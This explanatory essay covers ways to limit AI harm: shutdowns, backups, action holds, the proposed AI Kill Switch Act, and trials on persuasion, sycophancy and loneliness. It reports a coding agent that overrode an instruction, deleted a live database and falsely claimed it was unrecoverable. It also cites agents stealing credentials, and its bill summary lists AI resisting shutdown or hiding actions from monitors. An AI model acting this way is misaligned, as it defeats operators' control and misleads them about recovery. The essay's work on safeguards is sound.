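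The services also have to check whether a login is still valid at the moment of each action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a program that has lost the authority to do a job but never received the message, so it keeps working normally. Only a check at the system it is trying to change stops it. To use this method, the retailer would number each shift of refund agents, and the payment system would reject any refund from an earlier shift.

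### A shutdown by government order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who writes that the government had never before enforced export controls against an AI model in use.

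This shutdown took less than a day to carry out, but more than 100 US institutions regained Mythos 5 only on 27 June, after 15 days. Some organisations that lost access had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software, so the shutdown also stopped some defensive work. The order was aimed at one group of users but affected all users, because the company could not separate them. A developer that can switch off access for a single country or account can comply with a narrower order.

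Whether the shutdown prevented any harm is unclear. The government said a trusted partner had shown that people could bypass the safeguards and build a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators, and shared by competing models. If Anthropic is right, an attacker could have switched to another model.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could withdraw its models because the weights were on servers under its control. OpenAI could likewise move its research model's weights into restricted storage and remove the copies it had found elsewhere. A developer that has published its weights can't withdraw or restrict them in this way, because people who already have the files can keep them and pass them on even if the developer deletes the download page.

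Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model when its developer discovers a serious danger and asks them all to delete their copies. Even if 99.9% comply, 50 copies remain, and a person who wants to misuse the model is likely to keep one. Some users will also have trained the model further and published the results under new names. The developer can release a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it.

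A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer limit duration by shutting the model down. A bank can still refuse payments from an agent that runs on a downloaded model, and a hosting company can close the account of a customer who runs such a model on its computers.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips work only with a valid authorisation. Withdrawing it would stop whatever ran on them, in principle even a released model. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against people trying to get around it, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. The proposal also wouldn't affect chips people already own that lack the mechanism.

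### Restoring a database

Undoing works best on data, because a copy can be as good as the original. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and recovered it.

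An agent's account of what can be undone is therefore poor evidence. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered. Replit later announced that it would separate development databases from those serving real customers, which prevents this kind of deletion rather than reversing it.

Jarmak analyses a worse kind of database incident, in which the agent could reach the recovery data as well as the original. She describes both as being in one "failure domain", a set of things that a single fault or compromise can destroy together. A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't change this, because the damage the agent can do depends on its credentials.

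Testing the backups would not necessarily reveal the problem. Jarmak points out that a recovery procedure can pass its test while relying on credentials that, if compromised, would also let the means of recovery be destroyed. The company with the purchasing agent could restore its supplier database from backup every month and still lose the data if the agent used the same login to delete both the database and its backups.

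Backups that an agent can't reach solve this. The company could store them in a separate account that fetches the data itself, so the agent never holds a login for that account. It could also use storage that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file until a set period has passed. A disconnected disk also works if someone keeps it updated.

Such a backup is a generic safeguard that bounds the loss of data to whatever has changed since the last copy. If the company copies its database every night at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes it at 5 p.m., staff have to reconstruct 15 hours of changes from emails and receipts. Copying every hour would reduce the loss to at most an hour of changes.

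A second limit is that companies don't usually keep copies forever, so they can undo a change only if they notice it before the last good copy is deleted. If the company keeps each copy for 30 days and the agent replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, staff who notice after six weeks will find the false details in every remaining copy. Anthropic found its fourth break-in at least six months after it happened, so 30 days may be far too short for damage that nobody sees.

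A sudden shutdown can make it hard to know what needs undoing. Suppose the company stops the purchasing agent after it orders coolant but before it records the order. A replacement agent finds no record and orders again, or assumes the order went through when it didn't. Jarmak describes a remedy in which the agent records the intended action with a unique number before carrying it out. The replacement can then repeat the request with the same number, and the supplier's system should recognise it and return the earlier result. If the supplier can't do this, a person has to compare the records.

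### Effects with no undo

The company can restore its own database without anyone's permission. Once an effect is outside its systems, undoing it depends on other people and sometimes isn't possible at all:

| Effect | What people can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | Restore a copy | Gaps since the last copy |
| Leaked password | Replace it | Whatever a thief did with it first |
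| Leaked medical file | Ask recipients to delete it | Copies that nobody knows about |
| Completed bank transfer | Ask the receiving bank for the money | The whole loss, if the recipient has moved the money |
| Injury | Treat and compensate the person | Lasting disability or death |

The second and third rows both describe disclosures. Replacing a disclosed password removes most of the danger because the old one stops working, but a patient can't replace her medical history. The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds of information, and in September Casar was still asking what had happened to the credentials and data that the agents took.

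Shutdown and rollback don't help with the last three rows once the effect is complete. This fits Nagaraj and Lee's result that only prevention reduces irreversible losses. But an operator can often keep an action reversible for longer by delaying its final step. For example, an email program can wait before sending a message, and a database can mark records as deleted but erase them a month later.

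The length of the hold should depend on how long it takes to detect and stop a wrong action. Suppose a monitor detects a wrong refund 30 minutes after the agent orders it, staff receive the alert 30 minutes later, they take another 30 minutes to decide, and cancelling takes 15. If the payment system holds refunds for two hours, staff can cancel this one before the money leaves, because the whole process takes an hour and 45 minutes. With a one-hour hold, the money leaves before they decide.

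A hold doesn't suit every action. The coolant delivery can wait two hours, but a correction to a patient's dose may not be able to. A hold also protects only against errors that somebody notices in time, so an error that nobody finds for a week needs a different safeguard, such as a cap on the amount.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

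The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would set two thresholds. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and the company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year.

Companies above both thresholds would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

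- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

If the Secretary determined that an incident had occurred, he could, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order the company to take any of these steps in proportion to the incident. The company could ask him to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If he didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million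 a day.

The bill would shorten execution, because it would require a company to have a working shutdown mechanism before an incident. It would do much less for detection. Fifteen days is six times as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems, so in a similar case the government might first hear of the incident after it was over. The company could act sooner by itself.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it, because it counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that an attack on another company is no longer a test, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, was also involved. Courts would have to decide whether the bill applies.

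### The case for and against compulsory shutdown

The strongest reason for a legal duty to maintain a way of shutting down AI systems is that the company running a dangerous system also bears the losses from shutting it down. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports Lieu's view that companies currently have no such obligation, even as their systems move from answering questions to taking actions such as financial transactions. OpenAI's decisions to continue testing after warnings support the case for a duty. Its staff may have acted reasonably on what they knew, but a rule that someone outside the company can enforce doesn't depend on their judgement.

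Opponents of such a power can cite the June suspension as evidence of how governments would use it. Rozenshtein objects that the US shut down a leading model without any standard for when a shutdown is justified, on disputed facts and amid open political hostility towards the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should have the power, but with protection against arbitrary use.

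The bill partly addresses this objection. It lists the events that allow an order, requires the order to be proportionate and lets a court review it. A demonstrated way around a model's safeguards, the stated reason for the June order, would probably not be an incident under the bill. But the fourth kind of incident is so broad that, read literally, it could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, since nobody intended that goal. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against an excessive order.

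Sudden withdrawal can also hurt people who depend on the system. Suppose hospital pharmacies use a model to check prescriptions, and it catches 50 dangerous drug combinations a day that staff would otherwise miss. A two-week shutdown would let 700 of them through. If the pharmacies could switch to an earlier model that catches 45 a day, only 70 would get through. Whether the shutdown is worthwhile depends on how much harm the newer model was doing, which officials may not know when they decide.

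The bill would partly address this by requiring the department, when writing its rules, to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or earlier version. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat the infrastructure requirement, though an order that cut off hospitals over a minor incident would be hard to call proportionate.

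Some opposition is to AI regulation in general. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for strict rules in September, arguing that they would bankrupt the industry, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation can't be rushed.

### What was law by late November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. The rival FRONTIER Act, also bipartisan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, and so could prevent irreversible damage. Officials would also have to judge a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident, so the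 dispute over evidence in June would likely recur.

Constantin reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, under Article 93 of the AI Act. A withdrawal can end use in the EU within hours if the model runs on the developer's servers, but if the weights have been published, it can end only the official distribution.

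## Trials and surveys of harm from ordinary permitted use

A government needs an incident to justify ordering a shutdown, and some harms never produce one. Suppose a woman who has quarrelled with her sister over money asks a chatbot whether she should apologise, and it tells her she did nothing wrong. The chatbot has no tools, so there is no permission to remove, and one conversation is far below any rate limit. If the advice is bad, the sisters may not speak for years even though no safeguard failed.

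### Small effects on very many people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If an assistant reaches 1.2 billion weekly users and harms 0.1% of them, it harms 1.2 million people, though no single exchange would look like an incident.

A rate limit hardly constrains this. Even a strict limit of 20 messages an hour would let 1.2 billion users send up to 576 billion messages a day. As with the refund agents, limiting the number of messages doesn't limit the harm each one does.

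Hiring has the same problem. Suppose an employer's software shortlists 10% of the men who apply and 9% of equally qualified women. The software is allowed to make each rejection, and most of the rejected women would have been rejected anyway. Over 100,000 such applications from women, the gap leads to 1,000 lost interviews, and none of the women affected can tell.

Trials can detect small average effects that no individual would notice, but small trials may miss rare harms, just as small staged releases may miss rare faults. To reliably detect a rise in a harm from 0.1% to 0.2% of people, researchers would need about 23,000 participants in each group. The trials below are much smaller, so their null results don't rule out rare, severe harm.

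### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

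| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | How much further AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

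In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had given them false information.

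Most of the effect on opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous than those who had talked to a canvasser. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but people who use an assistant every day may hear the same case many times, and nobody has tested whether repetition makes the effect last.

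Changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself, and a charity might reasonably welcome these results. But the method would work equally well for a dishonest charity, and a permission system would treat both conversations the same way.

### Attachment to a chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

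People who talked to the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future. The friendlier versions had no discernible effect on emotional health or on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another).

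As the weeks passed, some participants wanted the AI more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern. If the same rate held for 100 million people, about 4.3 million more would show it. That extrapolation is very rough, because the pattern is not a diagnosis and the comparison is with an unusually cold chatbot rather than with no chatbot.

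Observational results look worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, not the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it more.

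The trial's randomised comparisons are also disputed. Fang and colleagues report slightly less loneliness and dependence among people who used voice instead of text, after adjusting for time spent. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the same trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Adjusting for time is questionable because the voice versions led people to spend more time, so the adjustment removes part of the effect of being assigned to voice.

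Taking the chatbot away gives a cleaner test. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Browser software blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The difference was still there two weeks after the block ended. The group also met more people face to face, and some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from the AI. Mood, general well-being and hours worked didn't change detectably.

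Participants knew whether AI was blocked, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. A fifth dropped out, more from the one-day group than the two-week group. Despite these limitations, the trial suggests that an assistant can slightly reduce human contact when people use it only for recipes and work.

### Flattering answers

A user who tells a chatbot about a quarrel has a good chance of hearing that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

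Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering model or a non-flattering one. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions after a single conversation, so they don't show how many people failed to apologise.

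Three weeks of flattery from a chatbot had smaller effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Satisfaction with real social life was 5.51 out of 7 in the flattered group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them, and were equally willing to admit that they might be wrong.

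Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects this small can still matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effect is real and lasts, but multiplying the estimate by that many users also multiplies any error in it.

Conlon and Schwardmann found an effect in the opposite direction. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned different ways ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who decided without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the AI to push people further apart.

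The likely reason is that even a flattering adviser mentions facts the person hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to flatter more, the benefit shrank, but people's choices still weren't more extreme than without AI. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary AI made people somewhat more accurate.

These results are less contradictory than they seem, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with franker AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI. A flattering assistant can be worse than a frank one and still better than deciding alone. The subject probably matters too, since someone dividing up an investment has less pride at stake than someone who has hurt her sister.

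### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI's effects on jobs are harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign AI to whole economies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from a large American payroll company. It reports a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall.

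In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and found average effects on both very close to zero.

Both findings could be correct, since one comes from Denmark and the other from the United States, and a study of workers who adopt chatbots can miss people whom firms never hired. But the American fall may also have other causes. Technology firms hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back as interest rates rose, and slower hiring often hurts beginners first. The American study compares workers within the same firm, which removes some of this problem but not all of it.

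If AI is responsible, the harm still can't be seen in individual cases. A firm that would have hired ten graduates hires nine. The AI hasn't rejected anyone, and the tenth graduate receives the same letter as the other unsuccessful applicants.

### What incident databases leave out

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates cases from a public database for 13 kinds of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. According to its description, the scale rates individual incidents and so "does not capture diffuse harms" such as labour displacement.

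Better reporting wouldn't fix this. The tracker has a category for psychological harm, so it can rate a case in which a chatbot drove one person into a crisis. But the people in the two-week trial could not have reported that ChatGPT made them 0.10 SD lonelier, because that figure exists only as a difference between two groups. The number of recorded incidents could therefore stay the same while a diffuse harm grew.

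### Fewer users, less use or no model

Three generic limits reach these harms, and all of them work by reducing ordinary use.

Restricting access caps the number of people exposed to an assistant. If the harmed share stayed at 0.1%, cutting users from 1.2 billion to 120 million would reduce the number harmed from 1.2 million to 120,000. But 1.08 billion people would lose the assistant, and only about one in 1,000 of them would have been harmed. Restricting access could even increase the harm from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence may go to whoever has the most capable systems, and a campaign with the only licence would face no equally persuasive opponent.

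Limiting each person's use is less drastic, but the evidence for it is mixed. Heavier users did worse in the trial by Fang and colleagues. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, though, people who used AI for longer each day gained no more from the break than lighter users did. People with older ChatGPT accounts gained more, and a daily cap doesn't change how long someone has had an account.

A cap on speed and length has better support, at least for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 50 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its effect on opinion fell by about 4 points, or 30%, to the same level as the coached debaters. The cap works without anyone having to identify the topic or the lie. But it only reduces persuasion and doesn't bound it, and the slowed AI could still hold a million conversations at once. It would also make the assistant impractical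 for ordinary work, since a programmer who asked 50 questions would spend about 77 minutes waiting.

Withdrawing a model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, ends new exposure to it, although users can move to a competitor. It doesn't reverse what has already happened. How much that matters depends on the harm. Most of the shift in opinion faded by itself, but a graduate who started her career two years late can't recover that time.

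Withdrawal also hurts some of the people it is meant to protect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Withdrawal takes the benefits away from everyone else too. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who value it most. If the average user valued an assistant at $5 a week, withdrawing it from 1.2 billion people would cost them $6 billion a week.

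### The case for studying named effects

These drawbacks support the view that generic limits are the wrong way to address harm from ordinary use. The measured harms are small, several of the trials found no change in well-being, and the same assistants help people make better decisions. Zhao and colleagues think complete abstention is unlikely to be practical or desirable, and prefer assistants that encourage contact with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues want developers to make models less flattering, because 54.6% of participants who tried three styles of chatbot preferred the flattering one.

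A developer can make such changes without taking the chatbot away from anyone. If it had asked how the sister saw the quarrel, the woman might have apologised, and she could still have used it for her tax return. For the effects in these trials, changes like this seem clearly better than a cap on users or minutes.

Somebody has to name an effect before a trial or survey can measure it. ChatGPT had been public for more than three years and had hundreds of millions of users when the two-week trial began. Flattery and loneliness were fairly easy to guess, but the next effect may not be.

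A developer could look for unforeseen effects by releasing each major change to a random 99% of users and comparing them with the rest. With 1.2 billion users, the comparison group would be 12 million people, far more than the 23,000 needed to detect a doubling of a one-in-1,000 harm, even if few answered a survey. Researchers would still have to choose what to ask about, but broad questions about health, work and friendships don't require a theory of how the assistant affects people. Researchers would learn little from the comparison about people who don't use the assistant, such as the sister or the graduate who wasn't hired, because they are in neither group.
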